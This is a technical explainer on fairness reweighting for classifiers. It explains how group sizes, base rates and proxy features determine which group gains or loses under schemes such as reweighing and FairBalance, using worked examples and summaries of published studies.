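# How group sizes, base rates and proxy features decide whether fairness reweighting works

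## Fairness interventions and the three dataset properties

Fairness reweighting is a machine-learning technique for training a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, so that its decisions differ less between groups defined by a protected attribute such as sex, race or age. Ordinary training counts every past case equally, while reweighting counts some cases more than others without changing their recorded features or outcomes. The best-known scheme, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders set out in 2012 and called reweighing, uses weights that make the protected attribute and the outcome statistically independent in the weighted data. It is simple and works with any classifier that accepts weights.

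Reweighing's results vary, even between studies of the same illness. Park and colleagues predicted postpartum depression from American Medicaid records, and their models flagged Black women far less often than White women. Reweighing raised the ratio between the two rates from 0.31 to 0.79 and nearly closed the gap in the share of true cases the models caught, according to the scoping review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*. Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, applied the same method to 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital. The difference in positive predictions between minority and non-Hispanic White patients shrank even more, from 23.8 percentage points to 2.2. But they warned that the weights might work against minority patients, whose depression more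 often goes undiagnosed. Because minority patients screened positive more often, reweighing gave extra weight to White patients' positive cases.

Even within a single dataset, reweighting can reduce bias, do nothing or create bias. Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, predicted which of 14,263 orthopaedic patients in Florida would be in high pain the day after surgery. Weighting by neighbourhood deprivation reduced the model's bias on that attribute but made its bias by race worse. Weighting by sex changed nothing, because men and women reported high pain at almost the same rate. Weighting by language created a bias where the model had shown none. The share of true high-pain cases it caught among non-English speakers rose from 0.91 to 1.35 times the share among English speakers. This result points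 to a risk but doesn't measure it reliably, because only 229 patients were non-English speakers, about 57 in each of the four test splits. The paper also describes its weights loosely, so they may not match Kamiran and Calders' exactly.

In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) trained random forests on eleven datasets, with Kamiran and Calders' weights and with equal weights. They scored each approach by the range of accuracy-fairness trade-offs its models offered, and found no significant difference overall, whether they defined fairness by positive predictions or by missed cases. Reweighting could still have helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

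Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, checked three standard datasets before training any model and found that weighting made the rate of positive labels equal across groups in each one. Differences in how well reweighting works must therefore come from what a classifier does with the weighted data and from which group's predictions have to change. This depends partly on the classifier. Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360*, reweighed census income data by race and saw little change in the bias curves of three kinds of model, while a random forest became more erratic. Much of the rest depends on the relative size of the groups, how much their rates of the outcome differ, and how well the other features predict group membership.

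### Measuring unfairness in a loan decision

A bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. In this binary classification problem, the label $Y$ is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default, and the prediction $\hat{Y}$ is 1 if the model approves the loan and 0 if it refuses. Applicants belong to group A or group B. The counts below are invented and assume that the bank knows whether every applicant would have repaid. In practice, a bank learns the true label only of the applicants it accepts (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022, *Turning the Tables*).

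| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 432 | 60 |
| Would repay, refused | 48 | 20 |
| Would default, approved | 48 | 12 |
| Would default, refused | 272 | 108 |
| All applicants | 800 | 200 |

The parity gap compares approvals and ignores whether they were right:

$$\text{parity gap} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B)$$

The model approves 480 of 800 applicants in group A and 72 of 200 in group B, so the gap in approval rates is 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24. A gap of zero is called demographic or statistical parity. Some papers report the ratio of the two rates, called disparate impact, which here is 0.36/0.60 = 0.60. By a rule of thumb from hiring, a ratio under 0.8 is a sign of bias.

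The false negative rate gap looks only at people who would have repaid, and compares how often the model turns them down:

$$\text{FNR gap} = P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, A) - P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, B)$$

The gap in false negative rates is 48/480 − 20/80 = 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15. It is negative because creditworthy applicants in group B are rejected more often than those in group A. Within each group, the false negative rate and the true positive rate add up to one, so if the gap in one rate is zero, the gap in the other is too. This condition is usually called equal opportunity.

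Equalized odds asks for more. The model must approve the two groups at the same rate among those who would repay, and also among those who would default:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

The true positive rates are 0.90 and 0.75, and the false positive rates are 48/320 = 0.15 and 12/120 = 0.10, so the example fails to equalize either rate. Exact equality is hard to achieve in practice. Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, therefore used the average of the differences in the two rates. Here the average is (0.15 + 0.05)/2 = 0.10.

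These measures can conflict. Suppose the bank had a perfect model that approved exactly the 560 applicants who would repay. It would make no errors and so would satisfy equalized odds, but it would still have a parity gap of 0.20, because 60% of group A and only 40% of group B would repay. To close that gap with the same number of loans, the bank would have to approve 56% of each group, or 448 people in A and 112 in B. It would then refuse at least 32 people in A who would have repaid and lend to at least 32 in B who would default. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) build on this point in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. They point out that people often use reweighing to even out error rates, but it acts as a parity intervention and has parity's drawbacks.

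Which errors harm people also depends on what a positive prediction means. In the loan example, it benefits the applicant. In the bank-account data of Jesus and colleagues, it means the model has flagged an application as fraudulent and the bank refuses the account, so false positives harm honest applicants. In depression screening, a positive prediction leads to care. Dang and colleagues prioritized equal true positive rates on their clinicians' advice, because a doctor can still correct a false alarm, but a missed patient may get no treatment.

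### Where reweighting sits among fairness interventions

Researchers group fairness interventions by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, and may involve relabelling some cases, transforming features so that they carry less information about the group, or attaching weights to cases. In-processing changes the training procedure, for example by adding a penalty for group differences to the quantity the model minimises, or by training a second model to guess the protected attribute from the main model's output and penalising the main model when the guess is right. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's output, for example by setting a different approval threshold for each group. Reweighting is a form of pre-processing, although the weights take effect during training, when they multiply each case's contribution to the model's error. Kamiran and Calders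 compute their weights directly from counts of group and label. Saini and colleagues also tested a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of weights and keeps those whose models score well on both accuracy and fairness.

### Group share, base rates and entanglement

Group share is the fraction of the dataset that belongs to a group, which is 0.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B in the loan example. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) combines the two shares into one number, the advantaged group's share minus the disadvantaged group's, which is 0.6 here. Groups with the same share can have very different head counts. A group that makes up 1.6% of a hospital cohort may be 229 people, while 1.6% of a million bank customers is 16,000, so any rate computed for the hospital group will be far noisier.

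The base rate is the share of a group that has the positive label, which medical papers call prevalence. The base-rate difference in the example is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Group shares and base rates determine the overall rate, 56%, which is 4 points from group A's rate and 16 points from group B's. A base rate describes recorded labels, which depend on who recorded them. Wong and colleagues took their labels from questionnaires that the hospital gave to every patient after a live birth. Many earlier models used diagnosis codes and prescriptions, which also reflect who received a diagnosis. Models trained on these labels tend to predict a higher risk for White women than for Black women.

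Entanglement is the extent to which the other features reveal the protected attribute. A feature that carries such information, alone or in combination with others, is a proxy. A first name on a job application can indicate sex, and so can a browsing history in which no single page would. Because proxies work jointly, checking features one at a time can miss them. Ceccon and colleagues instead train a second classifier $h$ to predict the protected attribute from all the other features, and score it by the area under its ROC curve. This score, the sAUC, equals the probability that $h$ ranks a random member of group B as more likely to belong to B than a random member of group A:

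$$\text{sAUC} = P\big(h(X_B) > h(X_A)\big)$$

Ties count half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect identification. Papers on medical imaging call the same property subgroup separability.

Suppose the bank's only feature is whether the applicant lives in a certain district, and that 70% of group B and 20% of group A live there. If we draw one applicant at random from each group, the pair is ranked correctly when only the group B applicant lives in the district, which has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The pair ties when both or neither live there, which has probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Ties count half, so the sAUC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. Ceccon and colleagues measured values from 0.68 to almost 1 across eight pairings of dataset and attribute.

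They also tested whether sAUC responds to entanglement alone. When they added an artificial feature that tracked the protected attribute more and more closely, sAUC rose and the group-share measure stayed flat. When they removed members of the disadvantaged group or falsified their labels, sAUC hardly changed on average, though it varied widely once almost none of the group remained. There is no agreed threshold for a "high" sAUC, and the score depends on the classifier $h$ that produces it, so a weak $h$ will understate the entanglement.

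A feature can reveal an applicant's group, predict the label, or do both. A record of missed payments may predict default well and look much the same in both groups. Income may predict repayment and also differ between the groups. The district could be a pure proxy, meaning that within each group, people repay equally often whether or not they live there. In that case, of the district's 160 applicants from A and 140 from B, 96 + 56 = 152 would repay, or 51%, compared with 408 of 700, or 58%, outside it. The district appears to predict repayment in the pooled data only because it has a larger share of group B, which has a lower base rate. A classifier that receives the district but not the group will give lower scores to everyone who lives there, including members of A. Dropping the district would not make the bank worse at telling good risks from bad within a group, whereas dropping income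 would.

### Models with and without the protected attribute

A model is attribute-aware if it receives the protected attribute as an input and attribute-blind if it does not. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, among other grounds, which keeps those attributes out of credit scores. In medicine, the pressure to leave out race comes from the profession. A model with race as an input can give different scores to two patients with identical findings, and Ionescu and colleagues note that using race in clinical models is contested and that developers often remove it.

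A model can be blind to an attribute, meaning it doesn't receive the attribute as an input, and still be trained with weights that depend on it. *Preparing for the bedside* describes a postpartum depression model that a health system was readying for clinical use. The developers tried setting the race inputs to zero in the existing model, retraining it without race, and applying three versions of reweighing. In two of those versions, they used each past patient's race to compute the weights but did not give it to the model as an input.

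Removing the protected attribute does little by itself when strong proxies remain. Dang and colleagues compared five mitigation methods over 32 combinations of model, dataset and protected attribute, using a score that weighted accuracy more heavily than fairness. Removing the attribute never scored best. Reweighing scored best in 12 combinations, and their own method, which adjusts thresholds by group, scored best in 18.

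How reweighting can change a model's predictions depends on whether the model is attribute-aware or attribute-blind. An attribute-aware model can raise or lower a whole group's scores through the group input. An attribute-blind model can shift them only through proxies, so the shift also affects people outside the group who resemble it, such as the members of A who live in the district. Published studies use both designs. Wong and colleagues and Davoudi and colleagues gave their models race as an input, while Ceccon and colleagues withheld the protected attribute. Ionescu and colleagues simulated features that carried no information about the group, so a model could distinguish A from B only through the group input.

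## How reweighing computes weights and shifts predictions

Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted training data in which a positive label is equally common in every group. One of their methods, massaging, changes labels: it turns some negatives in the disadvantaged group into positives, and the same number of positives in the other group into negatives, starting with the people closest to the decision boundary. They considered this intrusive. Reweighing leaves the labels alone. Each combination of group and label forms a cell, and the cell's weight is the share of the data it would hold if group and label were unrelated, divided by the share it actually holds:

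$$w(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)} = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid s)}$$

Here $s$ is the group, $y$ is the label, and each probability is a share of the training data. Because $P(s,y) = P(s)\,P(y \mid s)$, the group's share $P(s)$ cancels, which gives the shorter form. Group sizes still affect the weights through the overall rate $P(y)$.

The weights remove the link between group and label because multiplying a cell's share by its weight gives $P(s,y) \cdot w(s,y) = P(s)\,P(y)$, which is the definition of independence. Adding up the weighted cells of one group gives $P(s)$, so each group keeps its size, and adding up the weighted positive cells gives the original overall rate of positives. Kamiran and Calders wanted to keep that rate because positive decisions often use scarce resources, such as loans or university places.

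### Two groups with base rates of 30% and 10%

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. In the first group, 30% have the positive label, and in the second, 10% do, so the overall rate is 20%.

| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% group, positive | 300 | 0.20/0.30 = 0.67 | 200 |
| 30% group, negative | 700 | 0.80/0.70 = 1.14 | 800 |
| 10% group, positive | 100 | 0.20/0.10 = 2.00 | 200 |
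| 10% group, negative | 900 | 0.80/0.90 = 0.89 | 800 |

After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 20%. Massaging would need to flip 100 labels in each group to reach the same counts.

Reweighing gives positives more weight in a group whose base rate is below average, and negatives more weight in a group whose base rate is above it. A group's size does not decide this, although Saini and colleagues describe the upweighted positives as those of underrepresented groups. In their example, ten firefighters sit a promotion exam, and the one Hispanic candidate who gets promoted receives a weight of 1.8 because one in three Hispanic candidates was promoted, compared with six in ten overall. If a small group had a high promotion rate, its successes would be weighted down, as happened to positive cases among minority patients in Wong and colleagues' depression data.

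The illustration also shows how much one person can matter when a cell is small. Cells shrink quickly as attributes are added. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, treats every combination of the chosen attributes as a group, so sex and race with two values each make four groups, or eight cells with a binary outcome. By default, it includes every protected attribute in the dataset. If the data already have weights, it multiplies each one by the factor for its cell.

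Some learning algorithms don't accept weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders draw a new sample in which each cell has its weighted count, duplicating some people and dropping others. Choosing these people at random imitates reweighing. Preferential sampling instead chooses those nearest the decision boundary, which gives the same four cell counts but a different classifier. With a decision tree on census income data, preferential sampling cut the parity gap from 16.5 percentage points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. On the same data, reweighing generally gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than massaging.

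### From weights to log-odds

Kamiran and Calders argued that a classifier trained on data without discrimination would probably discriminate less, and tested this experimentally. For an attribute-aware model that learns the true probabilities, the effect can be calculated exactly.

Consider the people in group $s$ who share the same features, and let $p$ be the true probability that one of them has the positive label. Their odds of a positive label are $p/(1-p)$. Weighting multiplies the positives by $w(s,1)$ and the negatives by $w(s,0)$, so the odds in the weighted data become

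$$\frac{w(s,1)}{w(s,0)} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

On the log-odds scale, where $\text{logit}\,p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, multiplying by a factor means adding a constant. Inserting the weights gives that constant:

$$\log\frac{w(s,1)}{w(s,0)} = \text{logit}\,P(Y=1) - \text{logit}\,P(Y=1 \mid s)$$

The shift in log-odds does not depend on the features, so it is the same for everyone in a group. In the example, the log-odds are −1.39 for the overall rate of 20%, −0.85 for 30% and −2.20 for 10%. Predictions in the 30% group therefore shift by −1.39 + 0.85 = −0.54, and those in the 10% group by −1.39 + 2.20 = +0.81.

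Someone in the 30% group whose true probability is 50% gets a score of 37%, while someone in the 10% group with the same true probability gets 69%. If the model predicts positive at a score of 50% or more, members of the 30% group need a true probability of at least 63%, while members of the 10% group need only 31%. Reweighing an attribute-aware model is thus equivalent to training it normally and then setting a separate threshold for each group. The ranking of people within a group stays the same. Scores near 0% or 100% change little (a score of 99% in the 30% group falls only to 98.3%), which is one reason a parity gap can remain after reweighing.

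Kamiran and Calders thought a classifier ideally should not use the protected attribute when it makes predictions, partly because a user could be legally accountable for "reverse discrimination". They treated group-specific cut-offs as a theoretical benchmark. A model that follows their preference cannot apply a uniform shift to each group.

Ionescu and colleagues state the identity for logistic regression, a model that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient, to get the log-odds. They require a large sample, a model that includes group membership and has the correct form, and training without a penalty on large coefficients. Under these conditions, changes in the intercept and the group coefficient account for the whole shift, and the other coefficients stay the same. If the true relationship is curved and the model can only fit a straight line, the weights also change where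 the line fits best, so the other coefficients change too. A penalty can keep the group coefficient from changing enough to produce the full shift.

The derivation holds for any attribute-aware model that recovers the true probabilities in the weighted data, not only for logistic regression. Real models only approximate those probabilities. When Ionescu and colleagues tried five other classifiers, including a small neural network and tree-based models, error rates nearly always moved in the direction the formula implies, though by less in the tree-based models.

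### Weights based on counts

A simpler scheme gives every group the same total weight, so each person's weight is inversely proportional to their group's share of the data. These weights depend on only one of the three dataset properties, group share. They don't change the predictions of an attribute-aware model that meets the conditions above, because positives and negatives in the same group have the same weight, so the log-odds shift is zero. The weights can affect predictions when a model has to compromise between groups because it can't tell them apart or is too simple to fit both. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) describes a refinement, Fairness with Adaptive Weights, which keeps the group totals equal but gives more weight to the people in each group whom the model is likely to misclassify.

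Reweighing is one of several schemes that assign a weight to each group-and-label cell. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) proposed two others in *FairBalance*. FairBalance gives positives and negatives equal total weight within each group and keeps the groups' relative sizes. FairBalanceVariant gives all four cells equal total weight, so the groups also count equally. The two schemes are equivalent when the groups are the same size, as in the example. The weights in the table are scaled to average 1.

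| | 30% group: positive / negative weight | 10% group: positive / negative weight | Log-odds shifts (30% group, 10% group) | True probability needed for a positive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group totals | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0, 0 | 50%, 50% |
| Reweighing | 0.67 / 1.14 | 2.00 / 0.89 | −0.54, +0.81 | 63%, 31% |
| FairBalance | 1.67 / 0.71 | 5.00 / 0.56 | +0.85, +2.20 | 30%, 10% |

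Reweighing and FairBalance both shift the two groups by 1.35 relative to each other. FairBalance raises everyone by a further 1.39, so a person gets a positive prediction whenever their probability exceeds their own group's base rate. Its shift for each group depends only on that group's base rate, while Reweighing's also depends on group share, which affects the overall base rate.

Yu and colleagues chose their weights with equalized odds in mind. When a logistic regression with a group input finishes training, the weighted errors in each group cancel out:

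$$w(s,1)\,n_{s1}\,(1-c_{s1}) = w(s,0)\,n_{s0}\,c_{s0}$$

Here $n_{s1}$ and $n_{s0}$ are the numbers of positives and negatives in group $s$, and $c_{s1}$ and $c_{s0}$ are their average scores. For both average scores to be the same in every group, the weighted ratio of positives to negatives must be the same too. Ordinary training breaks this condition whenever base rates differ. Reweighing meets it, with a ratio of 1 to 4 in the example, but the condition is necessary but not sufficient, since many pairs of average scores satisfy the equation. With a ratio of 1 to 1, the equation reduces to $c_{s1} + c_{s0} = 1$, so the two averages have the same sum in every group, but one group's positives can still score lower on average than another's if its negatives score higher by the same amount.

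They tested this with logistic regression on 30 random splits of each of eight datasets. On census income, with groups formed by sex and race, they averaged each group's true and false positive rates and compared the highest average with the lowest. The difference was 0.14 without weights, 0.08 with reweighing and 0.03 with FairBalance, and accuracy was 0.85, 0.84 and 0.81 respectively. But on the gap in average scores among true positives, reweighing ranked in the top tier on six datasets and FairBalance on four. Balanced classes therefore have an advantage mostly on the combined measure that the algebra guarantees. The argument also depends on the recorded labels being correct.

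Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, compared equal group totals with equal cells in a small neural network on seven datasets. Equal group totals narrowed the equalized-odds gap on three datasets and widened it on four. Equal cells narrowed it on six. On the seventh, German Credit, the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.43, but group error rates there are noisy because the dataset has only 1,000 people. Equal cells also change the overall positive rate, which Kamiran and Calders's weights preserve. On the law school data, where most students pass the bar exam, accuracy dropped from 0.91 to 0.77. Equal cells narrowed the parity gap on only three of the seven datasets, perhaps because moving everyone's scores towards the middle of the scale can widen the difference in positive predictions even as the groups' log-odds get closer.

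Another option is to keep the cells but search for their weights, as Saini and colleagues did with a genetic algorithm. It began with 20 random sets of weights between 0 and 2, then recombined and altered the better sets over 50 generations. The evolved weights offered a better range of trade-offs between accuracy and parity than both reweighing and equal weights on ten of eleven datasets. When missed cases replaced parity as the fairness measure, they did so on only two. The comparison favours the search somewhat, because it tried 1,000 different weightings per run while the other methods reran a single weighting with 1,000 random seeds. Searched weights respond to whatever affects the validation scores, so they have no fixed link to group sizes, base rates or proxy features.

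### Weights that respond to the model's errors

Weights based on counts are fixed before training. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) instead describes a method that alternates between training a classifier and adjusting the penalty for positive predictions, raising it for a group that receives too many and lowering it for a group that receives too few. Each round is an ordinary weighted classification problem, in which a large enough penalty can also reverse a person's label. The final classifier picks at random among the classifiers trained in these rounds.

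For demographic parity between groups $a$ and $b$, the method adds an amount $\delta$ to the cost of a positive prediction for everyone in a group, whatever their label, subject to

$$P(a)\,\delta_a + P(b)\,\delta_b = 0$$

A group with a fifth of the data therefore gets an adjustment four times as large as the other group's, in the opposite direction. For equalized odds, the adjustments may differ by label, and they must balance in this way separately among the positives and among the negatives.

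Kamiran and Calders designed reweighing for parity, but Agarwal and colleagues note that its weights belong to the equalized-odds family. In the example, missing a positive in the 30% group now has a weight of 0.67 instead of 1, which shifts the loss by 0.33 against a positive prediction for people with positive labels. For people with negative labels, the shift against a positive prediction is 0.14, whereas the parity family would require the same shift for both labels. In the 10% group, the shifts favour a positive prediction, by 1.00 for people with positive labels and 0.11 for people with negative labels. The equalized-odds family requires the shifts to cancel across groups within each label, and here 300 × 0.33 cancels 100 × 1.00 among positives, while 700 × 0.14 cancels 900 × 0.11 among negatives.

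A method in that family achieves equalized odds only if its costs are also the right size. On four datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that reweighing gave efficient trade-offs between error and parity but often left a substantial gap. Their own method keeps adjusting the costs until the gap in the training data is within a chosen tolerance. Group share enters these costs directly, while base rates and entanglement affect them only through the gaps they produce in the predictions.

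Influence-based methods work at the level of individual people. They estimate how the model's errors on each group would change if one training example $z$ were removed, without retraining the model. Yang and colleagues calculate

$$I_a(z) = \sum_{j \in a} \nabla L(z_j)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where $\nabla L(z)$ is the direction in which example $z$ pulls the model's parameters and $H$ describes the curvature of the average loss. A negative value means that removing $z$ would reduce the total loss of group $a$. One version of their method finds the examples whose removal would help the disadvantaged group and hurt the advantaged one, and gives them all the same reduced weight. Another version sets a separate weight for each example. *FairIF* (2022) uses the same kind of estimate to solve for weights that make a chosen performance measure equal in both groups.

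In the neural-network comparison, Yang and colleagues' individual weights narrowed the equalized-odds gap on all seven datasets, and law school accuracy stayed at 0.91. Weighting cells equally left a smaller gap than the individual weights did on three datasets, including census income and the COMPAS criminal-justice data. Group sizes, base rates and proxy features can all affect the individual weights, since each can change how one person's record influences predictions for others. Group share also affects the weights directly, because the formula sums losses over a group's members, which gives a larger group a larger total. The estimate is rough for neural networks because it covers only the last layer.

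Worst-group training minimizes the highest average loss of any group by moving weight towards that group during training. It does not aim to close a gap between groups. Because it averages losses within each group, group share has no direct effect, but base rates do, sometimes in the opposite direction to reweighing. Suppose a model in the 30%/10% example has no useful features and must give everyone the same score. Outcomes are harder to predict in the 30% group because its base rate is closer to 50%, so all the weight goes to that group and everyone gets a score of 30%. With reweighing, everyone would get 20%. In an attribute-aware model that fits both groups, worst-group weights have no effect, for the same reason that equal group totals have none.

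When the groups are unknown, distributionally robust optimization can replace worst-group training. It requires a minimum size for the groups it should protect, and it concentrates on the examples with the largest losses. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* that many of those examples may be outliers or mislabeled. They instead use a second model, which takes each person's features and label as input and learns to put weight on regions of the data where the main model makes many errors. Every example keeps a weight of at least 1, and in practice the weights clustered near 1 and 4.

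In this approach, the second model can single out an unseen group only if membership can be inferred from the features and labels together. Lahoti and colleagues tested the approach on census income, law school and COMPAS data without giving either model the protected attributes. It raised the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positives above negatives, for the worst-off group on all three datasets. In further tests it worked well when groups made up a small share of the data or had different base rates, but its performance fell as the labels became noisier.

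## Base rates and group sizes: which group gains and which group pays

Reweighing moves each group's predictions away from the group's own base rate and towards the overall base rate. The overall rate averages the group rates in proportion to group share, so for two groups $a$ and $b$ with base rates $p_a$ and $p_b$,

$$P(Y=1) - p_a = P(b)\,(p_b - p_a)$$

The distance between a group's base rate and the overall rate is the difference between the two groups' base rates multiplied by the other group's share of the data. If $a$ makes up a fifth of the data and $b$ the rest, $a$'s base rate is four times as far from the overall rate as $b$'s. If the base rates are equal, both distances are zero, whatever the group sizes.

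The earlier example had two groups of equal size, with base rates of 30% and 10%. Changing only their relative sizes gives the following results for an attribute-aware model that learns the true probabilities.

| Share of the 30% group | Overall base rate | Log-odds shift, 30% group | Log-odds shift, 10% group | True probability needed for a positive prediction (30% group, 10% group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
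| 20% | 14% | −0.97 | +0.38 | 72%, 41% |
| 50% | 20% | −0.54 | +0.81 | 63%, 31% |
| 80% | 26% | −0.20 | +1.15 | 55%, 24% |

The sizes of the two shifts always add up to 1.35, the difference between the groups' log-odds. Group share only determines how that total is divided. The group with the 30% base rate gets 72% of the total shift when it is a small minority and 15% when it is a large majority. The same person in that group, with a true probability of 70%, gets a negative prediction in the first case and a positive one in the second.

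The smaller group doesn't always move further on the log-odds scale. Log-odds stretch the differences between low rates, so the 10% group moves more than the 30% group when the two are equal in size. It still moves more when it is somewhat larger, until the 30% group's share falls below about 40%.

Other parity methods also put most of the adjustment on the smaller group. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) derives the most accurate classifier whose parity gap stays within a given tolerance. If the classifier is attribute-aware, it raises the probability threshold for the group with more positive predictions and lowers it for the other, each in inverse proportion to the group's share. The smaller group's threshold moves more because changing that group's positive rate by one percentage point affects fewer people, so closing the gap there adds fewer errors to the total.

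In fraud detection, lowering a group's predicted odds of fraud can help that group. Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, give the counts for 900,000 training records from the bank-account fraud data of Jesus and colleagues. Applicants aged 50 or over account for 38,394 records, of which 1,332 (3.5%) are fraudulent, compared with 1.0% for younger applicants. Reweighing these records would multiply the predicted odds of fraud by 0.31 for every older applicant and by 1.11 for every younger one. The odds would change more for older applicants because their group is small and has the higher base rate. Honest older applicants would benefit, but the bank would miss more fraud in that group.

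### Ionescu and colleagues' simulations

In medical screening, a downward shift means missed cases. Ionescu and colleagues measured this effect in simulated data, where they could set the group sizes and base rates and knew that every label was correct. Group B always had a base rate of 10%. Group A had a base rate of about 7%, 10% or 13.5% and made up either 20% or 50% of the data, giving six conditions. Each person also had three features unrelated to group membership. For each condition, they generated 10,000 people, trained classifiers on 70% of them with and without reweighing, and compared the predictions for the other 30% at a threshold of 0.5. They repeated this 3,000 times.

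Reweighing changed almost nothing when the groups had equal base rates. When the rates differed, it roughly halved the parity gap of a logistic regression, from 4.1 percentage points to 2.1 when group A had the higher rate and from 3.8 to 1.7 when it had the lower one. The gap didn't close because, by the formula for the shift, reweighing removes only the difference in log-odds between the base rates, which was 0.34 for rates of 13.5% and 10%. The simulation gave members of the higher-rate group log-odds 0.7 above those of other people with the same features. The base rates differ by less than that because many people's features already put their probability close to 0% or 100%, where group membership makes little difference.

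The gap in false negative rates shrank more, from 10.3 points to 2.1 when group A had the higher base rate and from 15.8 to 2.6 when it had the lower one. Before reweighing, the model missed more cases in the group with the lower base rate, whose members reached the threshold less often. The gap narrowed partly because the model caught more of those cases and partly because it missed more in the other group. The table shows the results for the group with the higher base rate.

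| Size of the higher-rate group | Log-odds shift | Positive predictions (percentage points) | False negative rate (percentage points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Part of the narrowed gap due to the extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20%) | −0.26 | −1.5 | +6.1 | 82 | 74% |
| Half | −0.16 to −0.18 | −0.9 to −1.0 | +3.6 to +5.3 | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| Majority (80%) | −0.07 | −0.4 | +2.0 | 20 | 15% |

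The minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The last column closely matches the theory. If each group's share in narrowing the gap equaled its share of the total log-odds shift, the figures would be about 78%, 47% and 18%. But the shift alone doesn't determine how much error rates change. In two conditions with equal-sized groups and unequal base rates, the shift was nearly the same, but the false negative rate rose by 3.6 points in one and 5.3 in the other. In the condition with the larger rise, more of the higher-rate group's true cases had scores just above the threshold.

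These figures amount to a transfer from the minority to the majority. A population of 10,000 with a 20% minority would have about 270 cases in the minority and 800 in the majority. Reweighing would miss about 16 more minority cases and catch about 17 more majority cases. Because the minority is smaller, its loss per member would be about four times the majority's gain per member.

Overall accuracy does not show the transfer between groups. It changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier and condition, and had little room to change more. When the minority had the higher rate, the positive-prediction rates imply that fewer than 1% of the logistic regression's predictions changed, and the changes in one group offset those in the other. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that if the number of positive predictions is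 fixed, the smallest group's share of the data limits how much equalizing the groups can reduce overall accuracy. A small minority can therefore lose a lot without a visible change in overall accuracy.

Ionescu and colleagues' other five classifiers were a penalized logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest, gradient boosting and a decision tree. Across all six, reweighing raised the false negative rate of the group with the higher base rate by 3.9 to 6.2 points when that group was a minority and by 1.4 to 2.3 points when it was a majority. The decision tree's results were the least regular. Its increase was almost the same for a minority (4.5 points) as for a group with half the data (4.4). When the majority had the lower base rate, the majority's false negative rate didn't improve. The tree had almost no gap in false negative rates there before reweighing, about 0.3 points,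 and reweighing opened one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. A difference in base rates doesn't guarantee that a model has an error gap for reweighing to fix.

The simulations cover only one attribute with two groups, correct labels, base rates between 7% and 13.5%, a single threshold and untuned models. The features carried no information about the group, so the results can't be extended to attribute-blind models. The features also predicted the outcome far better than most clinical data do. The classifiers' AUCs were between 0.93 and 0.96, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for the postpartum depression models of Wong and colleagues. Before any mitigation, those models missed fewer cases among minority patients, as did the simulated models when the minority had the higher base rate, but the size of reweighing's effect may not be the same in clinical data.

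### Why unequal base rates force a choice

A group's positive-prediction rate is the sum of its correct and incorrect positives, $p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one sum from the other gives

$$\text{parity gap} = (p_a - p_b)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

A classifier that satisfies equalized odds flags both groups at the same rate only if their base rates are equal or if it flags true cases and other people equally often, which would make it useless. A useful classifier therefore can't satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds when base rates differ.

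In the simulations, reweighing left a parity gap of 2.1 points, about what the formula gives for equal error rates. The higher-rate minority had a TPR of 63% after reweighing, and the other figures imply an FPR of about 3%. The difference, 0.60, times the 3.5-point difference in base rates is 2.1 points. Reweighing thus brought the model close to equal error rates. Ionescu and colleagues call reweighing a parity intervention, which describes the weighted training data better than it describes these predictions.

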